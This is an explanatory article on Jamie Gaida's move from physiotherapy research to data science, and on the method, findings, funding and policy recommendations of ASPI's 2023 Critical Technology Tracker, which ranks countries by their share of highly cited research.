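# Jamie Gaida: career and work on ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker

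## From physiotherapy research to technology policy

Jamie Gaida is an Australian data scientist and former physiotherapy academic. He was the first author of the report that launched the Critical Technology Tracker, a website and series of reports from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra. The Tracker ranks countries by their share of highly cited research on critical technologies, meaning those that governments consider important to national security, the economy or society. *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (Gaida, Wong-Leung and colleagues, 2023) found China ahead in 37 of the 44 technologies it covered and the United States ahead in the other seven.

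The Australian Government founded ASPI in 2001 to provide it with fresh ideas on defence, security and strategic policy. ASPI describes itself as independent and non-partisan. It is a company with its own governing council, but the Department of Defence still partly funds it, as do other governments, businesses and civil society groups. Gaida worked in its International Cyber Policy Centre, later renamed Cyber, Technology and Security. The centre's analysts study cyber security, new technologies, disinformation and foreign interference, with much of their attention on China. They also train governments and companies in the region.

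### Physiotherapy and tendon research

According to his staff profile at the University of Canberra, Gaida received a Bachelor of Physiotherapy with honours from La Trobe University in April 2003. He worked as a clinician in the intensive care unit at Austin Health, on a chronic pain team at the Victorian Rehabilitation Centre and in a senior post at a foot and ankle practice. He received his PhD from Deakin University in April 2010, for a thesis in which he argued that body fat and its metabolic consequences contribute to Achilles tendinopathy, a painful disorder of the tendon that joins the calf to the heel. He spent a year of the doctorate at Umeå University in Sweden with Håkan Alfredson, a professor in its sports medicine unit, and did postdoctoral work there with a group studying neuropeptides, small proteins that carry signals between nerve cells.

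He became an associate professor and head of physiotherapy at Canberra. He joined the editorial boards of the *British Journal of Sports Medicine* in 2013 and *PLOS One* in 2018. From 2017 he also sat on a peer-review panel of the NHMRC, Australia's main funder of medical research.

Much of his published work was about why some people's tendons fail. His papers listed by the Australian Research Data Commons (ARDC) include a 2009 systematic review of 28 studies covering 19,949 people. In 18 of the studies' 42 separate groups, people with more body fat had more tendon injuries. The link was much more consistent in studies of clinical patients, where 81% of the results were positive, so the association seemed to depend on study design, according to the review. In a 2015 review on the same list, tendinopathy was more common in people with diabetes, with an odds ratio of 3.67 across 17 studies.

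Some of this research was closer to his later work on the Tracker. For the 2009 review, Gaida and his co-authors searched eight databases, then followed citations outward from the papers they found. One of the databases was Web of Science, the index of journal articles and citations from which the Tracker takes its data. Gaida also studied how research reaches the people who might use it. In a 2016 trial, he and his colleagues randomly assigned 494 health professionals to receive short points on treating tendinopathy through either Twitter or Facebook. Among the 317 whose responses they could analyse, knowledge improved in both groups, with no significant difference between them. The Canberra profile also describes him as a teacher who won over students convinced that they could not understand statistics.

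### The move into data science

There is less evidence for the years between the university and the think tank. The Org's *Jamie Gaida*, an entry in an online staff directory, lists him as a data scientist at the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which advises Australia's prime minister, from October 2019 to February 2022, and shows him moving directly to ASPI afterward. It also lists a Graduate Diploma in Data Science from Monash University but gives no date for it, so he may have taken it before he joined the department or while he worked there.

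This directory entry is also the evidence that the physiotherapist and the ASPI analyst are the same person. A shared name would not be enough to show this, and the author note in the 2023 report covers only his job at the time. There is good reason to accept the entry, because its account of his early career agrees with the Canberra profile on both degrees, the headship and the editorial boards, and its ASPI job title closely matches the one in the 2023 report. In *ASPI research*, an interview with Gaida about the new Tracker, Lee also introduced him as a specialist in statistics, data science and research ethics. Research ethics is an unusual speciality for an analyst of military technology, but it fits The Org's description of him as a former member of a university's human research ethics committee.

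The directory remains the only source for the Monash diploma and the exact dates of the government job. Such listings go out of date. The Org still places Gaida at ASPI, which he has left, and ARDC still lists the University of Canberra as his employer. An outdated current employer does not discredit an entry's account of earlier jobs, but the months given for them are best read as approximate.

### The Tracker's authors

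The start date in the directory fits ASPI's account of the project. ASPI (2023) said in the notes to a podcast of 31 March 2023 that the Tracker was based on a year of research and analysis, so the work would have begun around the time Gaida arrived.

The 2023 report has four authors. It lists Gaida as a senior analyst, project manager and data scientist in ASPI's cyber centre. Jennifer Wong-Leung, a physicist with an honorary post at the Australian National University, was a data scientist there, and Stephan Robin was a researcher. Danielle Cave, ASPI's director for executive, strategy and research, came from foreign policy. An older biographical note, the Lowy Institute's *Danielle Cave*, records that she was a research associate at the institute, a think tank in Sydney, before she became an analyst at ASPI's cyber centre.

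In March 2023 ASPI credited the website to the report's four authors and a fifth, Dannielle Pilgrim, a data analyst with a background in linguistics and forensic text comparison. Neither the website's list of authors nor the report's shows who designed the method, wrote the code or drafted the policy recommendations. Gaida's title of project manager suggests that he ran the work from day to day, and he explained the method in interviews, but all four authors are responsible for the report's arguments.

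His name is much harder to find on what followed. ASPI's *Our Reports* gives the dates of the releases:

| Date | Release | Authors | Gaida's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | Launch report on 44 technologies | Gaida, Wong-Leung, Robin, Cave | First-named author |
| 6 June 2023 | Seven more technologies, chosen for their relevance to AUKUS | None on the data release; three on the article | Unconfirmed |
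| 22 September 2023 | Thirteen more, in an update on sensors and biotechnology | Wong-Leung and Pilgrim on the sensors article | Not an author of the sensors article |
| 28 August 2024 | Two decades of data on 64 technologies | Wong-Leung, Robin, Cave | External reviewer |
| 1 December 2025 | Ten more technologies, for a total of 74 | Three on the article | Unconfirmed; he had left ASPI |

AUKUS is the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The June 2023 update consisted of a set of country rankings, ASPI's *AUKUS relevant technologies* (2023), and a commentary, *AUKUS* (2023), on The Strategist, ASPI's analysis site. Gaida was probably still working closely with the data, but this is a guess based on the update coming three months after the launch.

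It is clearer who wrote the September articles. *China is Leading the World in Naval Sensing and Navigation R&D* (2023), The Maritime Executive's reprint of the sensors article, ends with notes on Wong-Leung and Pilgrim, and Breaking Defense's *Aussie researchers warn Chinese ‘overwhelmingly’ ahead in sensor research* names the same two. They probably also wrote the companion piece on biotechnology, The Strategist's *ASPI’s critical tech tracker updates*, which refers to the sensors article as "our previous Strategist piece".

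The *Jamie Gaida* page at APO, a library of Australian policy research, similarly lists one report, the 2023 launch report. He helped build the Tracker and present its first results, and others have since extended it. Wong-Leung, the only one of the original four still on the staff, now leads the project.

### Leaving ASPI

Gaida left ASPI sometime between the end of March 2023 and late August 2024. He appeared with Cave on ASPI's podcast on 31 March 2023, and the episode notes linked to his ASPI staff page. *ASPI’s two-decade Critical Technology Tracker* (Wong Leung, Robin and Cave, 2024), published on 28 August 2024, lists him among the external reviewers it thanks. Reviewers see a report in draft, so he had presumably left some time before it was published.

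Two other sources confirm that he left ASPI but don't narrow down when. The Sydney Dialogue's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker*, a web page for a session at ASPI's technology summit, calls him a "Former Senior Analyst". The page doesn't date the session, and it also advertises the summit of December 2025, so someone may have updated his title long after the session. Even if the session was at the April 2023 summit, which the podcast was previewing, the title doesn't show that he left within days of the recording. ASPI's *Funding & Team* (2026) lists him, with Cave, Robin, Fergus Hanson and James Corera, among former staff who made "major, foundational and valuable contributions".

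His employment since then is undocumented.

### Who paid for the Tracker

Most of the money for the 2023 report was American. The report lists two funders: the Global Engagement Center, a US State Department body that countered foreign propaganda and disinformation, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US non-profit set up by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt to strengthen America's position in technology. The Australian Government partly funded the 2024 update. ASPI now names all three as funders of the Tracker's first version, from 2022 to 2024. In 2025 it moved its data products to paid subscriptions.

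Australian agencies also helped in kind. The Defence Science and Technology Group, the Defence Department's research arm, shared material that ASPI used to develop its database searches, and IP Australia, the patent office, supplied patent data for the 2024 report.

In 2021 the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet paid for an earlier, smaller project on critical technologies that, by ASPI's account, helped to set the direction of the Tracker. Gaida was a data scientist in that department at the time, by The Org's dates, but nothing connects him with the project. A large department has many data scientists, so the overlap is not evidence that he commissioned the project, worked on it or owed his next job to it.

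The obvious objection to this funding is that the sponsors had a stake in the study's findings. A US government office and an organisation devoted to American competitiveness paid for a study which concluded that the West was losing a technological competition with China and that democratic governments should spend more to catch up. A finding that the United States was comfortably ahead would have been less useful to both sponsors. ASPI's regular income from the Defence Department adds to the worry, because a sense of strategic threat helps justify larger defence budgets.

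ASPI's reply is a standard statement, printed in both the 2023 and 2024 reports, that it "remains independent in the content of the research and in all editorial judgements". The 2024 report adds that its opinions are the personal views of its authors and not a formal position of ASPI. Readers have no way to test these assurances. ASPI's openness about its method is worth more. It names its funders in the report, it sent drafts to outside reviewers, some of them anonymous, and it takes its papers from a commercial index. A sponsor cannot change how many highly cited papers on batteries list a Chinese address, and anyone who subscribes to the index can check the count for errors.

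Sponsorship could more easily influence which technologies are listed, how broad the search terms are, and what the authors recommend to governments than the count itself. In December 2025, after the move to subscriptions, The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* (2025) still had China ahead in 66 of 74 technologies, so the finding did not depend on continued American money. But the same institute produced that result using the same basic measure, so any slant from the Tracker's founding choices would have carried over.

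## How the Tracker ranks countries

The most important of those founding choices was to count highly cited papers. Gaida and colleagues also considered other measures. Patents are a rich source, but working out which country owns one is complicated. Reliable venture capital figures are hard to get for more than one country at a time, and government strategies show ambitions better than results. Detailed data on research funding around the world would have been ideal, but they could not find any. The advantage of papers is that journals everywhere follow much the same conventions, and nearly every paper lists its authors, their workplaces and the earlier work it cites.

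### Finding the papers

The Tracker began with 44 technologies. ASPI's *List of Technologies* (2025) says that ASPI drew heavily on a list the Australian Government had published in 2022, and used its definitions with minor changes. For each technology, ASPI wrote a search query for the Web of Science Core Collection, which leaves out many lesser journals. The searches included journal articles, conference papers and data papers from 2018 to 2022, and excluded book reviews, letters and retracted papers. The collection does not contain classified work or unpublished company research.

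A query is a string of search terms joined by words such as "and", "or" and "not". It misses relevant papers if it is too narrow and brings in irrelevant ones if it is too broad. The Tracker gives the example of small satellites, which engineers often call micro-satellites. In genetics, a microsatellite is a stretch of repeating DNA that is important in diagnosing cancer. Searching for that word alone would bring cancer papers into the results for a space technology, but omitting it would miss real research on satellites. The query therefore had to combine terms in a way that kept the engineering papers and excluded the genetics ones.

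The 44 queries found 2.2 million papers, including 526,738 on machine learning but only 871 on space launch systems. Some fields are bigger than others, but the wording of the queries also affects the counts. The category "AI algorithms and hardware accelerators" had only 2,172 papers, less than half a percent of the number for machine learning. ASPI's current definition of the category includes "the models and techniques for learning and decision-making", which seems to cover much of machine learning. The query must have been far narrower, so a reader who relies on the category's name could easily misjudge what its ranking measures.

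Within each technology, Gaida and his co-authors then took the most-cited 10% of papers from each year. They compared papers only within the same year because older papers have had longer to collect citations. This left about 241,000 papers, slightly more than a tenth of the total because of ties at the cut-off. Some earlier studies had used the top 1%, but that would have left about 22 papers on AI algorithms and nine on space launch.

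The cut-off is less reliable for the newest papers. When the report came out in March 2023, a paper from 2022 had had at most a little over a year to collect citations, so one or two early citations could determine whether it met the cut-off. The count also includes researchers' citations of their own work, which favours large organisations, as Zhang (2023) objected in *Chinese tech dominance more myth than reality*.

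### Dividing the credit

Many papers have authors in more than one country, so the Tracker uses fractional credit. Each paper is worth one point, its authors share the point equally, and an author with two institutions splits their share between them. ASPI's *Methodology* rejects giving each country a full point for every paper it contributed to, because this favours papers with many authors, especially collaborations with dozens of them.

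Suppose a paper has five authors, so that each receives 0.2. Three work in China, one works in the United States, and the fifth has one institution in each country. The credit is then:

- China: 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7
- United States: 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3

The Tracker added up these fractions for every highly cited paper on a technology and converted the totals to percentages. There were 229 such papers on AI algorithms, so China's share of 36.62% equals about 84 whole papers, and the American share of 13.26% equals about 30.

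The Tracker assigns credit by the address on the paper, so a Chinese citizen at a Californian university counts towards the American total. The equal split also doesn't reflect how much each author did. Gaida and colleagues defend fractional credit by citing research in which it better predicted who would win Nobel Prizes or fellowships of prestigious societies. That research is about individual scientists and doesn't show that the method is better for comparing countries. The stronger argument for fractional credit is that no paper should count more than once.

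Gaida and colleagues used the same fractions to rank institutions, which took more work. The papers contained 12.7 million author entries, with misspellings, abbreviations and several names for the same laboratory. The team also had to decide what to count as one institution. They counted the 116 institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as one and the ten campuses of the University of California as another, but kept the US Department of Energy's national laboratories separate. These decisions affect the rankings because a group counted as one institution takes only one place in a top ten, however large it is. Wong Leung and colleagues later split up the University of California but still ranked the Chinese Academy of Sciences as a single institution.

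### The H-index

The Tracker also gives each country and institution an H-index, the largest number h such that h of its papers have at least h citations each. To find it, one lists the papers from most to least cited and goes down the list until a paper's position is higher than its number of citations. The 2023 report has this example:

| Position in list | Citations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 5 |
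| 3 | 3 |
| … | … |
| 100 | 0 |

The H-index here is 3, because three papers have at least three citations each but fewer than four papers have at least four. The paper with 1,000 citations adds no more to the score than a paper with three would, and the many papers with few or no citations add nothing.

The Tracker uses two measures because each has a weakness that the other lacks. The H-index covers all five years together, so it favours papers from 2018 to 2020, which have had the most time to collect citations. The top 10% measure treats each year separately, but it counts a paper that just reaches the cut-off the same as one with a thousand citations. An institution's rank can differ noticeably between the two. In natural language processing, Microsoft came sixth by H-index and tenth by the top 10% measure. If the two measures put different countries first, the Tracker treats the race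 as too close to call.

The top 10% measure and the H-index use the same papers and citation counts, so a badly written query would distort both, and agreement between them is weaker evidence than it may seem. The Tracker uses the top 10% measure for its main country rankings and its lists of leading institutions. For institutions, the H-index produces too many ties because it is always a whole number.

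### Technology monopoly risk

The Tracker also rates how far expertise in a technology is concentrated in one country. It uses two figures: how many of the world's top ten institutions are in the leading country, and how many times larger that country's share of high-impact research is than the runner-up's. The rule for the rating is:

- **High:** at least eight of the top ten institutions and at least a threefold lead.
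- **Medium:** at least five of the top ten institutions and at least a twofold lead.
- **Low:** anything else.

A technology has to meet both conditions to move up a level. With a lead of 3.5 times but only four of the top institutions, it would still rate low. China led in all four of these technologies in 2023:

| Technology | China's share | Runner-up's share | Lead | Top-ten institutions in China | Rating |
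|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI algorithms and hardware accelerators | 36.62% | 13.26% | 2.76 times | 7 | Medium |
| Machine learning | 33.20% | 17.93% | 1.85 times | 7 | Low |
| Advanced radiofrequency communications | 29.65% | 9.50% | 3.12 times | 8 | High |
| Advanced optical communications | 37.69% | 12.76% | 2.95 times | 8 | Medium |

The top ten institutions in AI algorithms and the top ten in machine learning included the same number from China. Machine learning rated lower only because China's lead in that field was less than twofold.

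The ratings of the two communications technologies differed because of a small difference near a cut-off. The technologies were almost identical by the Tracker's two figures, and China's share was larger in optical communications, which got the lower rating. Optical communications had 1,952 highly cited papers. If about four papers' worth of American credit had gone to other countries instead, China's lead would have reached three times and the rating would have been high. The difference in ratings therefore gives policymakers almost no reason to treat the two technologies differently.

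The ratings have also changed between editions. In the 2024 figures from Wong Leung and colleagues, China had a 3.3-fold lead in radiofrequency communications but only six of the top ten institutions, which makes the rating medium. In optical communications it had a 3.6-fold lead and nine of the top ten, which makes the rating high. The two technologies' earlier ratings were the reverse. By ASPI's 2026 update, radiofrequency communications was high again. Machine learning rose from low in 2023 to medium in 2024, when China had a 2.4-fold lead and nine of the top ten institutions, and to high in 2026.

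Some of this probably reflects real changes in who publishes what. But ASPI also rewrote its search terms and regrouped its institutions for the 2024 edition, and the published figures don't separate the effects of those revisions from changes in the research. The two percentages and the number of institutions are more informative than the rating that summarises them.

### The talent tracker

The talent tracker follows researchers from the country of their first degree to those of their postgraduate training and current job. ASPI took the first ten names on each paper in the top 25% by citations. It used this wider group because sorting people by three successive countries leaves many small groups. Each researcher's latest workplace came from Web of Science, and their education came from ORCID, a free register that gives researchers a unique number and lets them record their own degrees and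 jobs.

Most authors were excluded because many had no ORCID number on their papers, and many of those who did had not listed both an undergraduate and a postgraduate degree.

| Technology | Authors | With an ORCID number | Complete career histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 349,189 | 85,432 | 14,605 |
| AI algorithms and hardware accelerators | 2,594 | 572 | 116 |
| Space launch systems | 1,003 | 208 | 30 |

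The proportion of usable histories was similarly small in all three, at 3% to 4.5%, but the sample sizes were very different. Adding or removing one person would not visibly change the machine learning chart, while one person makes up more than 3% of the space launch sample.

Gaida and colleagues warned readers to keep the sample sizes in mind, but their own summary gives precise percentages for a small group. In that summary, 68.6% of high-impact authors in advanced aircraft engines both trained and now work in China. A further 9.8% came to China after postgraduate training in the United States, 7.8% after training in the United Kingdom and 2% after training in Japan. There were only 85 complete histories for this technology, and these percentages all fit a group of 51 people, in which the 2% who trained in Japan would be one researcher.

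The samples aren't random either, as ASPI acknowledged, because they consist of people who keep their ORCID records up to date. The charts also count movements between countries without showing who moved at both stages. A chart may show people going from China to the United States for a doctorate and people going from the United States to China for a job. Many of these are probably the same people returning home, but the chart would look the same if the Chinese graduates had all stayed in the United States and Americans had moved to China.

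Larger samples would help with the first of these problems. ASPI's December 2025 update combined all 74 technologies into one chart, which made it possible to follow the researchers who wrote the top 1% of papers.

### The secret search terms

ASPI has never published its search terms, which numbered in the hundreds in 2023, so outsiders cannot reproduce its results. Gaida and colleagues said they withheld the terms to stop countries, organisations and individuals from manipulating future editions, and Wong Leung and colleagues gave the same reason in 2024.

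This worry is reasonable for small fields. Space launch had only 95 highly cited papers, so a university that knew the terms could climb the ranking by adding the right keywords to a few of its most successful papers. This would achieve very little in a field as large as machine learning, because keywords do not bring citations and a few papers would make little difference among more than 56,000. ASPI could also have published the 2023 terms after replacing them with better ones, or shown them to independent specialists in confidence.

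Because of this secrecy, subscribers to Web of Science who write their own query for batteries and get a different answer from ASPI's cannot tell whether ASPI made a mistake or searched for different things. The results have also been harder to see since the move to paid subscriptions. According to ASPI's *Research*, a page of frequently asked questions, only three technologies are free to view.

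The choice of search terms matters more when the lead is small. In 2023, China had 65.44% of the high-impact research on electric batteries and the runner-up had 11.87%, so a different sensible query is unlikely to change who leads. In quantum sensors, China led by 23.70% to 23.27%, a difference equivalent to about eight of 1,771 papers, and a slightly different query could easily have put the other country first.

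### Papers in English

The Tracker did not filter papers by language, but 98.7% of those it found were in English. It misses most of what appears in China's thousands of domestic journals. About 93% of those in science, technology, engineering and mathematics publish in Chinese, and Xi Jinping has urged scientists to publish their best work at home.

Gaida and colleagues replied that researchers send their most important work to prominent international journals because promotions and grants depend on it. They cited research in which scientists at China's more prestigious universities preferred international journals. They said Chinese researchers also receive large bonuses for papers in leading journals, but this may already have been out of date, since the same footnote cites a 2020 *Nature* article about China's ban on such payments. They also argued that if they added a Chinese database,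 they would have to explain why they had left out Japanese and Indian ones.

In the 2024 data, Chinese-language papers were 0.76% of the total but only 0.02% of the highly cited papers that determine the rankings. One likely reason is that the Tracker counts only citations from within the Core Collection, so a paper that is influential mainly among readers of Chinese journals gets little credit. This rule is meant to limit the effect of lesser journals that favour papers from their own country.

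This bias can't explain China's lead because, if anything, it works against China. The authors thought their results might slightly underestimate China, Japan, Germany and France. The bias could matter more lower in the rankings, where the gaps are tiny. In AI algorithms, third and fourth place were 0.05 percentage points apart, about a tenth of the credit for a single paper.

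## What Gaida and his co-authors concluded in 2023

By these measures, China led in 37 of the 44 technologies. The United States led in quantum computing, vaccines, small satellites, space launch systems, high performance computing, chip design and natural language processing. India and the UK came next, each ranking in the top five for 29 technologies. Gaida and his colleagues concluded that Western democracies were losing a global technological competition.

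They attributed China's lead to long-term planning. Hu Jintao told the Communist Party's 2012 congress that science and technology must have top priority in national development. Made in China 2025, a plan launched in 2015, aimed to build a world-leading industrial system that relied less on foreign companies. From 2017 to 2022, the number of technical experts on the party's Central Committee rose from fewer than 20 to almost 40.

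Their most detailed example is quantum communications, which uses the properties of light particles to reveal eavesdropping. Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 showed China how exposed it was to American spying, and the physicist Jian-Wei Pan then demonstrated the technology's potential to Xi Jinping. A national science plan made it a major project in 2016, and China went on to produce 31.47% of the high-impact research, nearly twice the American share. But the same plan made quantum computing a major project, and the United States produced 2.26 times China's share of the high-impact research in that field. China had until 2030 to meet the plan's target, but making quantum computing a priority had not yet put it ahead. Because they had only five years of papers, Gaida and his co-authors also couldn't show whether China's leads had appeared before or after the plans.

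Their main fear was that China might gain control of the world's supply of some critical technologies if it could turn its research into products and make them efficiently. The Chinese Communist Party had already shown that it would withhold goods to punish other governments. The authors also argued that research excellence takes a long time to build. This is the best reason to take their warning seriously, because a country that waits until it depends on Chinese products may need many years to develop an alternative.

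### How large the leads were

In their summary, Gaida and colleagues said that China "often" produced more than five times as much high-impact research as its closest competitor. By their own tables, it did so in six technologies:

| China's lead | Number of technologies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5 times | 6 | Hydrogen and ammonia for power (8.97), supercapacitors (8.81), electric batteries (5.51) |
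| 3 to 5 times | 6 | Photovoltaics (4.28), drones (3.50) |
| 2 to 3 times | 14 | Biological manufacturing (2.51), directed energy (2.05) |
| Less than 2 times | 11 | Nuclear energy (1.31), additive manufacturing (1.01) |

The median lead was 2.51 times. In additive manufacturing, which includes 3D printing, China's lead amounted to about four papers out of 2,353. In quantum sensors, the authors ranked China first in their table but wrote that the United States was leading, because it had the higher H-index. Under their own rule, quantum sensors were too close to call, so China clearly led in at most 36 technologies.

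Even if only leads of at least twofold count, China is ahead in 26 technologies and the United States in two: quantum computing and vaccines.

China led in all eight technologies that had a high technology monopoly risk: nanoscale materials, coatings, radiofrequency communications, hydrogen and ammonia for power, supercapacitors, electric batteries, synthetic biology and photonic sensors. Prakash (2023), in *As America obsesses over ChatGPT, it’s losing the race with China*, put the number at ten, which doesn't match the report's tables.

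### Hypersonics as an early warning

Gaida and his colleagues used hypersonic weapons as an example of how the Tracker could give early warning. In August 2021, China reportedly surprised US intelligence with its progress on a nuclear-capable hypersonic glide vehicle, which travels at more than five times the speed of sound. They argued that a tool like the Tracker would have made this progress less surprising. From 2018 to 2022, China produced 48.49% of the high-impact research on advanced aircraft engines, a category that includes hypersonics, while the United States produced 11.69%. Seven of the top ten institutions in the category were in China.

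China also led in related fields. A hypersonic vehicle needs surfaces that reduce friction and shed heat, and materials that can withstand high temperatures and forces. China had 58% of the high-impact research on coatings, 46% on novel metamaterials (materials engineered to have unusual properties) and 36% on high-specification machining. The authors thought that leads in so many related fields were more likely to come from decades of strategy than from coincidence.

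Looking for clusters of related research is a sensible way to use the data, but the example is weaker than it seems. The 48.49% figure includes papers published after the test, which nobody could have counted beforehand. The category is also a poor match for this weapon, because a rocket launches a glide vehicle, which then flies without an engine. China's interest in hypersonics was already public, and the authors' notes cite a *Science* article from January 2020 about Russia, China and the United States racing to build such weapons. A large share of the papers could have confirmed that interest, but it wouldn't have shown how close China was to a working weapon.

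Gaida and his co-authors also chose their example in hindsight. China had at least a fourfold lead in eight technologies, and they discussed the one where a surprising weapons test had followed. To judge whether the Tracker gives useful warnings, readers would also need to know how often a lead that large has no notable result.

### Artificial intelligence and computing

China led in seven of the ten technologies in the report's category for AI, computing and communications. These are the results without the two communications technologies, in both of which China led:

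| Technology | Leader | Leader's share | Runner-up's share | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI algorithms and hardware accelerators | China | 36.62% | 13.26% | 2.76 times |
| Distributed ledgers | China | 28.38% | 11.32% | 2.51 times |
| Advanced data analytics | China | 31.23% | 15.45% | 2.02 times |
| Machine learning | China | 33.20% | 17.93% | 1.85 times |
| Protective cybersecurity | China | 23.33% | 16.80% | 1.33 times |
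| High performance computing | United States | 29.31% | 25.57% | 1.15 times |
| Chip design and fabrication | United States | 24.18% | 21.19% | 1.14 times |
| Natural language processing | United States | 25.73% | 23.57% | 1.09 times |

The machine learning result is the strongest evidence of a Chinese lead in AI research. China's lead in that field was equivalent to about 8,600 highly cited papers, compared with about 54 in AI algorithms, where the ratio was larger but the search was much narrower.

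The American leads were all small. In chip design, the lead was equivalent to about 23 papers. Taiwan ranked ninth in that field, although it supplied more than 90% of the world's advanced chips, so the ranking is a poor guide to who makes them.

Natural language processing is the field closest to chatbots, and Google was its top institution. Prakash's headline contrasted America's obsession with ChatGPT and its losses to China elsewhere, but the article didn't mention that natural language processing was one of the seven fields in which the United States led. That lead was narrow, and Asia Times reported that ASPI's December 2025 update had China clearly ahead in generative AI, a closely related field that was newly added.

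Gaida and his colleagues asked whether the United States could overturn what they called China's potential future leadership in AI. They put much of their hope in alliances. They thought a US–European alliance on chips would hold China back, because the Dutch company ASML was the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to make the most advanced chips.

### The military consequences

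The authors expected AI to help decide future wars. More efficient AI hardware and better batteries would let soldiers carry more capable equipment, and China led in research on both. Better batteries would also let drones fly further. China had 3.5 times the runner-up's share of high-impact research on drones and swarms, and researchers at Zhejiang University had shown a swarm finding its own way through a complex environment and identifying people. China also led by about two to one in research on directed energy, which can destroy a drone's electronics.

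They also worried that China's leads in quantum communications, post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to withstand quantum computers), photonic sensors and optical communications increased the risk that Western intelligence agencies would no longer be able to read Chinese messages. They saw America's lead in quantum computing as a mitigating factor, but quantum computers would be of little help against post-quantum encryption. Whether China's messages become unreadable also depends more on which encryption it adopts than on who published the research.

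Their most serious claim was that, as the perceived gap in capability narrowed, China would expect to lose less by taking Taiwan by force, and the risk of a war between major powers could rise. This goes far beyond their data. They had no data on either side's military equipment, and the note supporting the claim cites a *Foreign Policy* article on international relations theory. Highly cited papers on AI hardware and batteries would be only a small factor in a decision to invade.

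### The 23 recommendations

Gaida and colleagues grouped their recommendations into four themes:

| Theme | Number | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Investment, commercialisation and talent | 12 | Tax breaks for venture capital, public money to match private investment, national strategies, commercialisation hubs, technology visas, more funding for research degrees, scholarships, higher PhD stipends, workforce training, money for think tanks, stricter visa screening, limits on experts' movement |
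| Global partnerships | 3 | Joint research and supply arrangements, dividing technologies among allies, shared research grants |
| Intelligence | 5 | A strategy for agencies, a centre on Chinese technology, closer work with allies, closer work with business and researchers, more public speaking by intelligence chiefs |
| Moonshots | 3 | Sovereign wealth funds, a share of them for high-risk projects, a Technology Act in each country |

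The proposal to fund think tanks' technology programs would benefit organisations like ASPI.

The technology visas would let researchers move easily among the members of groups such as AUKUS and the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States). People who came to train would have a guaranteed period of work afterwards and an easier route to permanent residency.

The **sovereign wealth funds** would invest in research and new companies alongside industry. Gaida and his co-authors suggested setting them at 0.5% to 0.7% of gross national income and adding to them each year, but didn't make clear whether the percentage was the size of the fund or the yearly contribution. In a country with an income of $2 trillion, 0.5% is $10 billion. That would be a major program as a yearly contribution, but a $10 billion fund that spent only its returns would provide about $500 million a year at a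 5% return.

The **centre on Chinese technology** would belong to Japan and the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the United States. It would start with public sources, because governments can share these more quickly than secret ones. Gaida and his co-authors also wanted intelligence agencies to find out how far ahead China really was, which the authors' own data could not fully show.

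Gaida and his co-authors acknowledged that **limiting experts' movement** was their most controversial idea. They wanted governments to examine narrow restrictions on people with rare and dangerous expertise, such as a leading scientist who might run a nuclear or cyber program in Russia, China or Iran. Under their proposed safeguards, governments would have to identify a serious risk to national security, weigh it against the person's freedom of movement and intrude as little as possible. Governments would also list the countries and research areas covered, to make the rules clear.

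Gaida and his co-authors cited as a precedent a US rule against Americans working for Chinese chip companies. Wright (2023), in *China’s ‘stunning’ tech research lead a ‘wake-up’ call*, noted that the rule also applied to green card holders and covered only some companies. Such limits would probably have little effect on the flow of talent that the authors described. Researchers with postgraduate training in a Five Eyes country wrote one-fifth of China's high-impact papers, but many of them were probably Chinese citizens who had gone home, and visa screening would affect them more.

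The case for cooperation is stronger in some fields than in others. Gaida and his co-authors pointed out that democracies together led in many technologies. But China alone produced more than half of the high-impact research in six of the eight high-risk fields, so in those six even all other countries combined would have been behind. The report doesn't test whether any of the 23 policies would work. ASPI maintains that all of them "remain relevant".

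### What Gaida said himself

In his interview with Lee, Gaida called the findings a "significant wake-up call" for democracies and described the recommendations as ambitious. Asked what American lawmakers should do, he began with closer cooperation through the EU, the Quad and AUKUS. He then stressed technology visas, sovereign wealth funds, and intelligence sharing between the Five Eyes and Japan. He presented the visas as a way to exchange knowledge and said the funds should help commercialise technologies in which countries were already strong.

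He didn't mention limits on experts' movement or stricter visa screening. He may have preferred the cooperative proposals, but he was briefly answering a question about how to catch up, so the omission isn't evidence that he opposed the others.

He argued more broadly to Prakash that the West had relied too much on the idea that innovation can happen only in free markets led by venture capital and entrepreneurs. He thought the Tracker's data challenged this idea and showed China "delivering upon its strategic vision". The data do show that a country with heavy state direction can produce a great deal of influential research, but they are much weaker evidence about venture capital, which mostly pays for turning ideas into products. In the 2023 report, Gaida and his co-authors recommended tax changes to encourage more venture capital.

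At the Sydney Dialogue, he and Cave also discussed the leading AI companies and Australia's performance. Gaida's documented public views are about competition between countries, and he has made no known statement on AI safety.

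## Does a research lead foretell a technological lead?

Gaida's warning to democracies depends on a forecast. He told Lee that influential research doesn't immediately give a country factories or weapons, but is a "really important leading indicator" of what the country might be capable of in five or ten years. ASPI published the report in March 2023, so his forecast is for between 2028 and 2033.

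A research lead may foretell a technological lead because research comes early in a technology's life and takes a long time to build up. Wong Leung and colleagues estimated that a developing country needs about two decades to establish world-leading research. By then it has trained people and working laboratories, which a rival can't quickly buy. China also has institutions that turn research into businesses. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, which ranks first in more of the Tracker's technologies than any other institution, counted more than 2,000 companies that had grown out of its research by 2022. It established or helped to create the computer maker Lenovo and the AI chip designer Cambricon.

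Sceptics answer that a citation records only that one researcher mentioned another's paper, and doesn't show that a country can make something reliable at a price people will pay. Manufacturing also takes suppliers, machine tools, money and skills that people learn on the job and seldom write down. Gaida and colleagues accepted much of this, and relayed a reviewer's question about whether someone who folds paper well but can't yet make decent paper is really good at origami. They still thought highly cited research was a reliable measure of a country's potential.

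### From papers to patents

Their main evidence was that inventors use highly cited papers. In research they cited, patents referred to 80% of the top 0.01% of papers, ranked by citations over three years, 60% of the top 0.1% and 40% of the top 1%, but almost never to papers in the bottom half. Patents that cited papers directly were also worth 26% more on average than comparable patents that didn't, although more of these science-based patents were worth little and a few were worth a great deal.

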